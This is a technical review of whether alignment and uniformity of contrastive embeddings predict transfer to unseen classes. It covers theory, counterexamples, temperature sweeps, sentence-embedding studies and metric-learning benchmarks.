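The theoretical case for even spread starts from Wang and Isola's proof that, with enough negatives, the contrastive loss separates into two terms. One depends only on the positive pairs, and the other is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. The theorem applies to the data a network trains on, so extending it to unseen classes requires further assumptions. Without them the argument fails, because an encoder can minimize both terms and still classify at chance.

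### The theorem

Let f(x) be the embedding of an input x, (x, y) a positive pair, and x⁻ a negative from the same data. As the number of negatives M grows without limit at a fixed temperature τ,

loss − log M → −(1/τ) × [ average of f(x)·f(y) ] + average over x of log [ average over x⁻ of e^(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ) ].

The first term is lowest when the encoder maps both members of every positive pair to the same point. It equals L_align with α = 2, up to a scale factor and a constant. If some encoder can spread the data perfectly evenly over the hypersphere, only encoders that do so minimise the second term.

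The first half of the proof is mostly routine. For one anchor, the loss is −p/τ plus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Subtracting log M divides the sum inside the logarithm by M, which gives an average over the M negatives plus a term e^(p/τ)/M from the positive. As M grows, the positive's term goes to zero and, by the law of large numbers, the average over M random negatives approaches the average over all the data.

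The second half shows that an even spread minimises the second term. This term is the average, over embeddings u, of the logarithm of the crowding at u, where crowding is the average of e^(u·v/τ) over all embeddings v. Wang and Isola show that some distribution attains the minimum. At that minimum, moving a little mass can't lower the term further, which implies that the crowding is the same at almost every occupied point. The average of the logarithm therefore equals the logarithm of the average, so the second term equals L_uniform with t = 1/(2τ), plus a constant. Only the even spread minimises L_uniform. The usual t = 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.25.

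The gap between the loss with M negatives and its limit shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many negatives. However, the constants in the proof are very large at low temperatures. One error term is e^(2/τ)/M, which is about 7,400 for τ = 0.1 and M = 65,536, even though the true gap can't exceed about 20 at that temperature. Several of the best contrastive encoders in Wang and Isola's experiments used temperatures of 0.1 or less. The real error is probably far smaller than the bound, but the proof doesn't establish that.

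The theorem doesn't involve classes, seen or unseen. Its averages are all taken over the training data, and the encoder can be almost any function. The loss doesn't include photographs of the 100 held-out bird species, so an encoder could minimise it and still map all of those photographs to the same point.

### Even spread as preserved information

Wang and Isola also interpret the second term as a measure of entropy, which is highest on the sphere when the embeddings are evenly spread. On a finite dataset, the term equals minus an estimate of the embeddings' entropy, plus a constant. The estimate replaces each embedding with a smooth bump whose width depends on τ, sums the bumps into a density, and takes minus the average of its logarithm over the embeddings. Since an encoder always gives the same output for the same input, the entropy estimate is also an estimate of mutual information,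 which is how much an embedding reveals about its input. L_uniform has a similar interpretation. Trosten, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) proved in *Hubs and Hyperspheres* that minimising a nearly identical quantity maximises an estimate of Rényi entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy.

Spread could help with new classes by making a network learn features that it doesn't need for the training classes. Suppose wing bars don't help tell the 100 training species apart. A network that only has to classify those species can ignore wing bars, but then it can't distinguish two new species that differ only in their wing bars. A network that has to keep all its training photographs apart needs more features, which may include wing bars.

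The features that spread preserves may not be the ones that distinguish unseen classes. Entropy depends on how well the embeddings distinguish photographs, regardless of which features they use, and the foliage behind a bird identifies a photograph as well as its plumage does. If the embeddings encode foliage, differences in it would add to the distance between two birds of the same species in a retrieval test. Wang and Isola cite evidence that training on a tighter bound on mutual information often gives worse representations, so preserving more information isn't always an improvement.

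### Fewer hubs

Spreading embeddings evenly could also help the nearest-neighbour search. In high-dimensional data, some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others. A photograph that is a hub will be the top match for birds of many species, and most of those matches will be wrong.

Hubs tend to form near the mean of the data. For embeddings of length one with mean μ, the average squared distance from a point x to all the others is 2 − 2x·μ, so a point in the direction of μ is closer to the others on average. Differences in density also tend to produce hubs, because points in crowded areas appear in more neighbour lists.

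Trosten and colleagues proved that a uniform distribution on the sphere has zero mean and a density that doesn't change in any direction along the surface. From this they conclude that embedding points uniformly eliminates hubness.

The result assumes an exactly uniform distribution, but any real test has a finite number of points, and by chance some will be the nearest neighbour of several others, which is a mild form of hubness. In many dimensions, the number of points that have a given point as their nearest neighbour roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. If the 5,924 held-out bird photographs were spread at random, over a third would not be the nearest neighbour of any other photograph, and the highest count for a single photograph would be about six.

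The result also applies only to the points being searched, which in the bird test are the new photographs. A network could spread its training birds evenly and still put all the new ones in one patch of the sphere, with a mean far from zero. Trosten and colleagues avoid this by rearranging the embeddings of the new classes directly on a sphere for each few-shot task. Their method balances evenness against keeping similar items together, and it raised few-shot accuracy. They warn that spreading the points evenly without any other constraint would probably break up the classes.

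### The random-placement counterexample

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Chaos is a Ladder*, constructed an encoder with near-perfect alignment and uniformity but no class structure at all. For the bird photographs, the construction goes as follows:

1. Choose alterations so mild that no two photographs ever produce the same altered copy.
2. Give each of the 5,864 training photographs a random point on the sphere, ignoring its species.
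3. Send every altered copy to the point of its original. The members of each augmentation pair now coincide, so L_align is 0.
4. Compute L_uniform. In 128 dimensions it is about −3.94, the best possible value, because the points are random.
5. Pick any region of the sphere. If there are enough photographs, it contains all the species in equal proportions, so a classifier that assigns the region to one species is right about 1% of the time.

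In general, accuracy with K classes is at most 1/K plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. The extra amount arises because a classifier can partly memorise a small dataset. Retrieval involves no fitting, so it fails at any dataset size. Each photograph's nearest neighbour is a random other photograph, so Recall@1 is about 1%.

Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved a more general version in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*. With any encoder, the embeddings of different photographs can be swapped, moving each photograph's altered copies along with it, without making the loss worse, because the sphere still has the same points and the positive pairs are still as close. Yet with two equally common classes, some rearrangement brings every linear classifier close to 50% accuracy, provided that the embeddings have few dimensions relative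 to the number of inputs. So if altered copies of different photographs never coincide, the value of the loss can't guarantee anything about classification.

### Overlapping augmentations

Wang and colleagues solve this by dropping the assumption that alterations are mild. Contrastive training typically crops images aggressively, and photographs of two different cars can look almost the same once both are cropped to a wheel. If the two photographs produce an identical crop, that crop has only one embedding, so perfect alignment forces both photographs to share it.

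Wang and colleagues use a graph in which each photograph is a node and two nodes are linked if the photographs can produce the same altered copy. Suppose that a path of links connects any two photographs of a class, that alterations never change the class, and that alignment is perfect. All the photographs of a class must then share one point, which rules out random placement. Under these assumptions, they prove that the classification loss equals the contrastive loss, apart from a constant and an error of order M^(−1/2).

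Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, allow for imperfect alignment. With both losses computed at temperature 1 and rescaled so that the number of classes or negatives doesn't matter, they prove

classification loss ≤ contrastive loss + 2Dε + 4√α + e/√M.

Here D is the largest radius, in links, of any class's graph, and ε is the largest distance between the members of a positive pair. α is an upper limit on the share of pairs whose members belong to different classes. On this scale, guessing has a classification loss of 0, and 100 perfectly collapsed classes at right angles to one another have a loss of about −0.98. The random-placement encoder has a contrastive loss of about −1.00 and a classification loss of 0.

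The bound is informative only under very favourable conditions. With 65,536 negatives, the last term is only 0.01. But if 1% of pairs cross a class boundary, the third term is 0.4, and a radius of 5 with an ε of 0.1 adds 1.0, which is as much as the whole difference between perfect classification and guessing. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) has an error bound that doesn't require altered copies of different images in a class to coincide, because it uses the smallest distance between them.

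If each class collapses to a point, as in this solution, the network loses the within-class differences that were supposed to help it recognise unseen classes. The proofs also assume that the pretraining data contains every class to be recognised.

### Inductive bias

Saunshi and colleagues doubt that there is enough overlap in practice. For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they trained a network to identify which of 5,000 images an altered copy came from. Average accuracy on new copies was above 99.5%, even with the standard strong alterations. A few ambiguous copies might still be enough to connect a class in the graph, but they would have little effect on the average loss. Saunshi and colleagues show that an earlier guarantee, based on a similar graph, requires the loss to exceed its minimum by no more than about the square of the share of copies that are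 ambiguous. If that share is 0.5%, the margin is on the order of 0.000025.

Contrastive learning works anyway, and they attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of a given architecture and training method to find some solutions more easily than others. In their example, each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The class depends only on the first few entries, and the alterations shrink all the others by a random factor. The signs still reveal the original list, so altered copies of different inputs never coincide.

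| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand to be useful | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed by hand to be useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the worst loss in the table and nearly the best accuracy, because it is too simple to represent the useless solution. Saunshi and colleagues found the same effect in image networks when they added a few pseudorandom pixels to each CIFAR-10 image, so that the pixels identified the source of every altered copy. Two flexible architectures, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, reached a much lower loss than a ResNet but classified at close to chance. The ResNet made little use of the extra pixels and still classified well.

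Later theory supports the general point. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, show that a network of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that when training pairs don't meet a diversity condition, the contrastive loss can't recover the structure that generated the data, however much data there is, unless the architecture restricts the possible solutions.

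Inductive bias is also the most plausible link to unseen classes. An image network applies the same filters to every picture, so similar pictures tend to get similar embeddings even if their species is new. It is reasonable to expect this to hold for new classes, though none of these proofs establishes it. Inductive bias also limits what uniformity can predict. Among networks with the same architecture and training method, the more evenly spread one may well transfer better. Between architectures, however, a lower contrastive loss can go with much worse accuracy, as it did with the extra pixels.

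### Same-class pairs

Training on same-class pairs removes the counterexample for the training classes. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the two members of a pair are drawn independently from the same class, pulling them together is equivalent to pulling each embedding towards its class centre. Random placement then gives a same-class L_align of about 2, while a good encoder's would be close to 0.

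However, the counterexample can still occur for new classes. The network with 100 collapsed training species at right angles could place each photograph of any other species, together with its altered copies, at a random point. No training pair includes a new species, so no loss or measurement on the training data can reveal the problem.

| | Everything placed at random | Only new species placed at random |
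|---|---|---|
| L_align on augmentation pairs | 0 | 0 |
| Same-class L_align, training species | 2 | 0 |
| L_uniform, training species | −3.94 | −3.57 |
| L_uniform, new species | −3.94 | −3.94 |
| Recall@1, training species | 1% | 100% |
| Recall@1, new species | 1% | 1% |

Unlabeled photographs of the new species don't reveal the failure either, because their L_uniform and augmentation L_align are both perfect. Same-class L_align on the new species would reveal it, but computing that requires labels.

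No real network would behave quite like this, but one could realistically keep only the features that separate its training species. New species that share those features would then overlap. A guarantee for unseen classes therefore needs either an assumption about how they relate to the training classes or a measurement on the new classes themselves.

### Bounds for new classes

Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, take the first approach. They assume that positive pairs are independent draws from the same hidden class, that embeddings have bounded length, and that each class centre moves by at most a fixed distance between the training and target data. For a class with no counterpart in training, they measure how far its centre lies from the convex hull of the training centres (the set of all their weighted averages).

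Their printed formula subtracts the effect of the shift from the error bound, although they describe it as a penalty, so the formula isn't reliable as printed. Distance from the convex hull of the training centres is also an odd measure of how hard a new species is to retrieve. If the training centres are at right angles to each other, a new species at right angles to all of them is far from the hull, yet it would be easy to retrieve. Their main experiments use corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy fell steadily as the class centres moved, but the classes were the same ten throughout.

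Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, instead measure the target classes. For classes i and j they define

V = (variance of class i along the line between the two centres) / (squared distance between the centres).

Like Snell and colleagues, they assign each input to the nearest estimated class centre. As the number of examples grows, the chance of mistaking class i for class j is at most about 4V. A mistake occurs only when an embedding lies more than halfway towards the other centre, measured along the line between the two centres. Variation perpendicular to that line has no effect. They also show that no bound based on this variance alone can have a factor smaller than 4.

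The full theorem requires a fixed encoder, at least ten labelled examples per class, and a positive expected margin, meaning that embeddings are on average closer to their own estimated centre than to the others. Its corrections for having few examples depend on the total variance within classes. The theorem covers unseen classes because it makes no assumption about the training data. But computing V requires labels for those classes, and the bound does not include L_uniform.

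The bound also sums the risk from every competing class. If the standard deviation along the line is a tenth of the distance between centres, V is 0.01 and each competitor adds at most 4%. That is useful for two classes, but with 100 classes the total is 396%. Luthra and colleagues tested the theorem on pairs of classes from mini-ImageNet, where the bound closely followed the measured error. However, their image-only encoders had trained on ImageNet, which contains mini-ImageNet, so those classes were not new.

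The same formula shows how even spread could help. Suppose that the centres of the new species are at right angles, that same-class L_align is 1, and that each species varies equally in all 128 directions. The variance within a species is then 0.5, but only 1/128 of it lies along the line to any other centre. The squared distance between centres is 1, so V is about 0.004 and each competitor adds at most 1.6%. Retrieval would work too, since cosines within a species would average 0.5 and those between species would rarely exceed 0.3. If all the variation lay along the line between centres instead, V would be 0.5 and the bound would be useless. Loose classes are therefore much less of a problem when they vary in many directions, provided that photographs of a new species share a centre well away from the others, which can't be determined from L_uniform.

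## Training sweeps of self-supervised encoders

The claim that L_uniform and L_align predict performance rests mainly on experiments, because theory alone can't establish it. Wang and Isola ran the first ones in 2020, training hundreds of encoders under different settings. Among the image encoders, those with low values on both measures mostly did best on a later task. Later sweeps, particularly those over temperature and those on text, gave less consistent results.

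### The original 523 encoders

Wang and Isola trained encoders without labels on four datasets:

- **STL-10**, small photographs in ten classes: 306 encoders, tested with a linear probe and with a vote among the five nearest labelled neighbours.
- **NYU-Depth-V2**, indoor scenes: 64 encoders, tested by training a small network to predict depth from their features.
- **ImageNet-100**, a random 100 of the ImageNet classes: 45 encoders, tested with a linear probe.
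- **BookCorpus**, sentences from books: 108 encoders, tested by training a classifier to tell positive from negative film and product reviews.

Wang and Isola trained each encoder to minimise a weighted sum of the contrastive loss, L_align and L_uniform, in which any weight could be zero. The sweep also varied the temperature, the exponent α (1 or 2), the constant t (1 to 8), the batch size, the number of dimensions, the learning rate, the length of training and the encoder's initial weights. For each dataset, they plotted L_align against L_uniform for every encoder, using colour to show performance. The best encoders had low values of both measures.

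They also tested whether the two measures could replace the contrastive loss. The table compares the best encoder trained on the contrastive loss alone with the best one trained only on L_align and L_uniform. The row for full ImageNet comes from a comparison outside the four sweeps.

| Test | Contrastive loss | L_align and L_uniform |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, accuracy | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet-100, accuracy | 72.80% | 74.60% |
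| ImageNet, accuracy | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| NYU-Depth-V2, squared error (lower is better) | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
| BookCorpus, film reviews, accuracy | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| BookCorpus, product reviews, accuracy | 83.86% | 80.95% |

Only the ImageNet-100 gain is large enough to matter. On full ImageNet, the contrastive figure is a mean of five runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and the other figure has no reported spread. On STL-10, cross-validation picked an encoder trained on a mixture of losses as the best, but it scored 81.06%, slightly below the encoder trained on the two measures, so cross-validation evidently can't distinguish encoders that differ by a tenth of a point. The depth result reverses when the predictor uses an earlier layer (0.7575 against 0.7592).

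On BookCorpus, the contrastive loss scored three to four points higher. Unlike the image methods, the sentence method, Quick-Thought Vectors, uses separate encoders for the two sentences, doesn't normalise during training and doesn't draw its batches at random. Any of these differences might explain the reversal, but Wang and Isola didn't test them separately. In the BookCorpus scatter plot, good encoders still scored low on both measures, so the measures could be useful for describing sentence encoders but a poor choice of training loss.

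### The inverted U

When Wang and Isola varied the relative weights of alignment and uniformity on STL-10, accuracy was highest at intermediate weights and fell when either measure dominated. With too much weight on alignment, the encoder mapped every input to the same point.

A short calculation shows why. Let D be the average squared distance between random inputs, and let r be the ratio of the positive-pair distance to it, so that L_align = r × D. By Jensen's inequality, L_uniform is at least −t × D. With weights a on alignment and b on uniformity,

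a × L_align + b × L_uniform ≥ (a × r − b × t) × D.

Wang and Isola trained encoders on a weighted sum of two losses, with weight a on alignment and weight b on uniformity. A collapsed encoder, which maps every input to the same point, has a total loss of exactly 0. Let t be the scale parameter in the uniformity loss, and let r be the mean squared distance between positive pairs divided by the mean squared distance between random pairs. If a/b is larger than t/r, every encoder with that r has a loss above 0, so collapsing gives a lower loss. With t = 2 and r = 1/2, the limit is 4. Wang and Isola found that accuracy stayed fairly good, and barely depended on the exact weights, as long as a/b was below about 4.

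Wang and Isola also ran a more direct test, in which they took an STL-10 encoder trained at far too high a temperature (2.5) and continued training it on L_align, L_uniform or both. Training on either one alone improved that measure but worsened the other measure and accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily only when they trained on both. They describe this as evidence of a causal effect, which is reasonable for the pair of measures. But the result is a counterexample for uniformity by itself, because training on L_uniform alone spread the embeddings more evenly while accuracy fell.

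### What the plots leave open

Wang and Isola report "strong agreement" between the measures and performance, but they show it with coloured plots and give no correlation coefficient. The plots show that good encoders fall in one corner, but not how well the measures rank the encoders within that corner, which somebody choosing among ten well-trained bird networks would need to know. The settings also included some that produce collapsed encoders, which almost any measure of spread would separate from the rest.

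Within each dataset, the encoders were trained on the same images or sentences, with the same kind of positive pair and closely related losses. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it gives little evidence about networks whose architectures differ. For those, Saunshi and colleagues found that a lower contrastive loss could go with much worse accuracy.

The tests relied on target labels and didn't involve new classes. An ImageNet-100 encoder, for example, had already trained on unlabelled photographs of all 100 classes. The sweep is good evidence only that the two measures together track the quality of image representations.

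### Temperature and tolerance

Changing the temperature of the contrastive loss is a simple way to vary how spread out the embeddings are while keeping everything else fixed. In *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, Wang and Liu (2020) showed that the loss pushes a negative away with a force proportional to e^(n/τ), where n is the negative's cosine with the anchor and τ is the temperature. If two negatives have cosines of 0.6 and 0.2, the loss pushes the closer one 1.5 times as hard as the other at a temperature of 1, and about 300 times as hard at 0.07.

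The closest negatives are often members of the anchor's own class, since the loss doesn't use labels. A low temperature therefore spreads the embeddings evenly but also pushes members of the same class apart. Wang and Liu call this the uniformity–tolerance dilemma, where tolerance is the mean cosine similarity between members of the same class.

Encoders were trained at twelve temperatures from 0.05 to 1.0 on each of four image datasets and tested with linear probes. Accuracy again followed an inverted U as temperature increased, peaking at 0.2 or 0.3. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 49.8% at the lowest temperature to 56.4% at 0.3, then fell to 48.3% at 1.0.

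These curves allow a rough check of uniformity as a predictor. If embeddings become steadily less evenly spread as the temperature rises, as Wang and Liu observed in general, then ranking the encoders by evenness is the same as ranking them by temperature. Ranked this way, all twelve encoders give a Spearman correlation between evenness and accuracy of 0.45 on ImageNet-100, 0.35 on CIFAR-100, 0.11 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and −0.21 on CIFAR-10. Without the three lowest temperatures, the ImageNet-100 correlation rises to 1. How well uniformity appears to predict accuracy in a sweep can therefore depend heavily on the range of temperatures covered.

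Wang and Liu also tried a "hard" loss that ignores all but the few thousand negatives closest to the anchor. These are some of their ImageNet-100 results:

| Loss | Temperature | L_uniform | Same-class cosine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.07 | −3.92 | 0.09 | 71.5% |
| Ordinary | 0.3 | −3.69 | 0.38 | 75.1% |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | −3.32 | 0.43 | 69.0% |
| Hard | 0.07 | −3.93 | 0.07 | 68.3% |
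| Hard | 0.3 | −3.93 | 0.10 | 74.2% |
| Hard | 0.7 | −3.93 | 0.12 | 74.7% |

With the hard loss, L_uniform is the same to two decimal places at all three temperatures, but accuracy differs by more than six points. Tolerance rises a little, which might explain the gain. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy with the hard loss rose five points between temperatures of 0.07 and 0.7, while L_uniform and tolerance stayed almost constant. The missing factor may be the alignment of augmentation pairs, which improved with temperature under the ordinary loss.

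Wang and Liu trained encoders on a loss that pushes all negatives equally hard, which is the limit of the contrastive loss at very high temperature. This loss depends on the negatives only through their average cosine, which is the same whether embeddings are split evenly between two opposite points or spread evenly over the sphere. ImageNet-100 accuracy dropped to 48.1%, with an L_uniform of −1.74. Applying the same loss to only the nearest negatives brought accuracy back to 74.3%.

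No temperature is universally best. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) reports that 0.05 was the best of five values for a sentence model and that performance fell sharply at 1. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) adapts the temperature during training instead of fixing one value.

### Sentence embeddings

Gao and colleagues applied the two measures to text. They started from BERT, a language model whose sentence embeddings lie in a narrow cone. Their unsupervised method passes each sentence through the network twice, switching off a different random tenth of the units each time (dropout), and treats the two resulting embeddings as a positive pair. A supervised version uses pairs of sentences in which the first implies the second.

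Their main test is semantic textual similarity. People rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and a model's score is the Spearman correlation, times 100, between those ratings and the cosine similarities of its sentence embeddings. The test uses no classifier, so it is closer to retrieval than a linear probe is, but it has no classes, seen or unseen.

Models with both better alignment and better uniformity generally scored higher. Plain BERT had good alignment but poor uniformity, and averaged 56.7 over seven test sets. Whitening, which rescales the finished embeddings to equalise their variance in every direction, greatly improved uniformity but somewhat worsened alignment, and scored 66.3. Unsupervised SimCSE improved uniformity while keeping alignment good, and scored 76.3. The supervised version scored 81.6.

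This evidence is not fully independent, because Gao and colleagues computed L_align on pairs that people had rated above 4 out of 5 in one of the test sets. Placing such pairs close together is part of the task, so L_align partly measures performance on the task itself.

One of their ablations supports the same conclusion as the STL-10 fine-tuning. If dropout turns off the same units in both passes, the two embeddings of a sentence are identical and the positive pair provides no training signal, so training only pushes different sentences apart. Uniformity improved greatly in this version too, but alignment deteriorated, and the score on the development set was 43.6, compared with 82.5 when the dropped units differed between passes.

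With a fitted classifier, unsupervised SimCSE scored 85.8% on seven classification tasks and averaged BERT embeddings scored 84.9%, a gap of less than one point, compared with nearly 20 on similarity. Gao and colleagues also found that whitening lowered classification accuracy, and concluded that good uniformity doesn't produce better embeddings for such tasks. Unlike a test based on raw cosines, a fitted classifier can compensate for embeddings that lie in a narrow cone.

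Supervision makes uniformity a worse predictor of scores even on similarity tests. *DebCSE* (2023) reports an L_uniform of −2.26 for unsupervised SimCSE and −1.13 for supervised SimCSE, with L_align at 0.38 and 0.16. The supervised model is less uniform but scored five points higher. A weighted sum of the two measures ranks the models correctly only if L_align has more than five times the weight of L_uniform, whereas the best STL-10 encoder used nearly equal weights.

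Because there are no agreed weights for alignment and uniformity, almost any result can be explained afterwards by one or the other. *EASE* (2022) reports that its multilingual sentence model was less uniform than SimCSE but better aligned, and attributes the model's better performance to alignment. In *Non-Linguistic Supervision for Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2022), a model that also trained on images was better aligned than one that also trained on audio but scored lower, and the paper attributes the lower score to uniformity. Both explanations may be right, but they were made after the results were known.

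The most carefully matched comparison in text goes against the pattern. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) compared three models at each of two sizes in both Japanese and English: an encoder trained from scratch to fill in masked words, a decoder trained from scratch to predict the next word, and a decoder that already had far more pretraining. All twelve models then received the same contrastive training. Contrastive training worsened L_uniform in every setting for the models trained from scratch, moving it from −1.80 to −0.99 in the smaller Japanese encoder. Among the smaller models, the decoder trained from scratch had the best alignment but the worst average performance in both languages. In Japanese it scored 57.1, against 62.1 for the encoder and 62.8 for the pretrained decoder. Three models per setting is too few for a correlation,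 but neither alignment nor uniformity ranked the models consistently.

*llm-jp-modernbert* (2025) similarly notes that the measures don't correlate between pretrained models and their fine-tuned versions. This is likely because both measures are averages. *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) makes this point about a related measure, the overlap between the similarities of positive and negative pairs. Two training strategies with nearly the same overlap differed by 5.1 points on a benchmark, because retrieval depends on the order of each query's candidates and not on the overall distributions.

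Two language studies from 2026 measure alignment over same-class pairs. *Predict and Reconstruct* compares a model trained to fill in masked words with a hybrid that also predicts the embeddings of missing passages. On film reviews, the hybrid had an L_uniform of −0.160 and a linear-probe accuracy of 67.6%, while the masked-word model had −0.052 and 68.7%. Both L_uniform values are close to total collapse, so the study compares two models with very crowded embeddings after a short training run.

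The paper's explanation is that classes are tighter in the masked-word model. Its evidence is a same-class distance of at most 0.002, which can't describe the same normalised embeddings as its L_uniform of −0.052. That L_uniform requires an average squared distance of at least 0.026 over all pairs. With two equally common classes and 0.002 within each, the distance between classes would be about 0.05. By the bound of Luthra and colleagues, a nearest-centre classifier would then have an error rate of at most about 8%, but the linear probe's error rate was 31%. The paper mentions normalisation only for uniformity, so it probably computed alignment on unnormalised vectors, and its explanation remains untested.

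*Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) reports alignment and uniformity for three training methods across six pairings of training and test datasets. The paper's own method had the best same-class alignment in four pairings and the best uniformity in three. Embeddings within each class were still very spread out, with an alignment of 1.74 (a mean same-class cosine of only 0.13) when the method was trained and tested on the same dataset.

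### Image sweeps since 2025

Newer image experiments vary factors that the original sweep held fixed, such as augmentation strength. Zhang and colleagues varied the augmentations on CIFAR-10 and found that the contrastive loss mostly stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 while linear-probe accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. Since the contrastive loss combines alignment and uniformity, this suggests that those two measures are informative mainly among encoders trained on the same kind of positive pair. Zhang and colleagues' own label-free measure had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with accuracy.

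The outcome also depends on what the embeddings are used for. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, followed sixteen self-supervised methods through training. Classification generally kept improving, but segmentation, which labels every part of an image, got worse late in training. RankMe, the effective number of directions the embeddings use, had an average Kendall correlation of −0.08 with segmentation performance across checkpoints. Computing RankMe on image patches instead of whole images raised the correlation to 0.24. Adding an estimate of class separation, based on automatic clustering instead of labels, raised it to 0.57.

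The strongest recent support comes from *LeJEPA* (2025). Its training loss has one term that pulls views of an image together and another that pushes the embeddings towards a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The directions of such a Gaussian are spread evenly over the sphere, so the loss closely resembles a weighted sum of L_align and L_uniform. Across different learning rates, training lengths and loss weights, the Spearman correlation between lower loss and higher linear-probe accuracy was about 0.85. Dividing the loss by a power of the weight on the Gaussian term raised the correlation to nearly 0.99, though the exponent was chosen with knowledge of the accuracies. Unlike the 2020 plots, these correlations quantify the agreement between loss and accuracy, but they cover both terms together, so they don't show how much spread contributes.

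Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that the Gaussian target is too strict because it requires an embedding's length to be independent of its direction, which conflicts with the alignment term. Dropping that requirement improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points. Their version still constrains the distribution of directions, so the result is evidence against the Gaussian target, not against spreading embeddings evenly on the sphere.

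*λ-JEPA Spectral Anti-Collapse Regularization for Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a result that is harder to reconcile with the claim that uniformity predicts transfer. LeJEPA applies its Gaussian term after a projector, which users discard. Adding a second Gaussian term directly to the encoder's output made the embeddings that users keep more Gaussian, but linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by 1.4 points and nearest-neighbour accuracy by 4.3. If spread mainly helped distance-based tests, as *Predict and Reconstruct* suggests, nearest-neighbour accuracy should have fallen less. However, positive pairs also moved further apart, so the extra spread again came with worse alignment.

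## Correlations with retrieval of unseen classes

Most sweeps of self-supervised encoders measured transfer with classifiers fitted to target labels. Deep metric learning offers a more direct test, because researchers train a network on one set of classes and score its retrieval on another without further training. In the best-known study, networks whose embeddings used more directions retrieved unseen classes better. But the study didn't measure L_uniform, and the correlation became unreliable when some of the same researchers later varied which classes they held out.

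### Three benchmarks with separate classes

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets: CUB200-2011 (birds), CARS196 (car models), and Stanford Online Products, which has a separate class for each of its 22,634 products.

| | CUB200-2011 | CARS196 | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training classes | 100 | 98 | 11,318 |
| Test classes | 100 | 98 | 11,316 |
| Training images | 5,864 | 8,054 | 59,551 |
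| Test images | 5,924 | 8,131 | 60,502 |
| Training images per class | 59 | 82 | 5 |
| Recall@1 after ImageNet training only | 43.8% | 36.4% | 48.7% |
| Recall@1 after training on the dataset | 58.5–63.1% | 70.6–81.7% | 67.9–78.4% |

The last two rows come from Roth and colleagues, who trained ResNet-50 networks with many losses. Training on half of the classes greatly improves retrieval of the other half, but on the bird dataset the choice of loss changes Recall@1 by less than five points. Repeated runs with the same loss on that dataset have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.7 points, so no measure could reliably rank the losses with middling Recall@1.

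### Spectral decay and Recall@1

Before 2020, papers on metric learning often used different networks, image sizes and embedding sizes, so it was unclear how much of a gain came from a new loss. Roth and colleagues removed most of these differences. In their main comparison, all networks used 128-dimensional embeddings, the same image cropping, a fixed learning rate and the same number of passes through the data, and each result was a mean over five runs. They varied the loss and the method of selecting training examples, in 18 combinations (16 on the products dataset).

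The losses fall into three families. Ranking losses compare distances between images. The triplet loss, for example, penalises the network unless an anchor image is closer, by some margin, to an image of its own class than to one of another class. Proxy losses represent each class by one or more learned points, and classification losses adapt the loss of an ordinary classifier. The families performed much more similarly under equal conditions than the original papers had suggested.

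For each network, Roth and colleagues computed four quantities on the training embeddings: the mean distance within classes, the mean distance between class centres, the ratio of the two, and spectral decay, which is low when the singular values are nearly equal. Only spectral decay correlated consistently with Recall@1, with coefficients below −0.63 on all three datasets. Networks whose embeddings used more directions therefore tended to do better on unseen classes.

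Their explanation is that a network discards whatever doesn't help it separate the training classes. They illustrate this with a small network that maps points from a plane onto a circle. The training classes differ only in horizontal position, and the test classes only in vertical position. After ordinary training, the network mapped all the test points to a single place, because separating the training classes didn't require the vertical coordinate.

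The correlation is evidence for the claim, but it is weaker than it looks. If −0.63 is a Pearson coefficient, a straight line explains 40% of the variation in Recall@1. With 18 networks, the coefficient is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.85. The networks also aren't independent, since four use the same triplet loss with different ways of selecting triplets. The one that selects them at random came last on all three datasets, and an outlier like that can strengthen a correlation considerably.

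Recall@1 on another dataset is a simpler predictor. Across the 18 combinations, the published Recall@1 on the cars has a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with Recall@1 on the birds, or 0.89 without the random triplets. The correlation between the products and the birds is 0.82. So someone choosing a loss for a new set of birds would probably do better to look up which loss worked best on cars than to measure spectral decay. Spectral decay would be more useful for choosing between networks that have no results on other datasets, but this study doesn't test that.

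### The density ratio

The ratio of the distance within classes to the distance between class centres, called embedding space density, is higher for looser classes. If the class centres are at right angles to each other and two members of a class have an average cosine of c, the ratio is roughly

density = √( (1 − c) / c ).

It is 0 when every class collapses to a point, 0.33 when c is 0.9, and 1 when c is 0.5.

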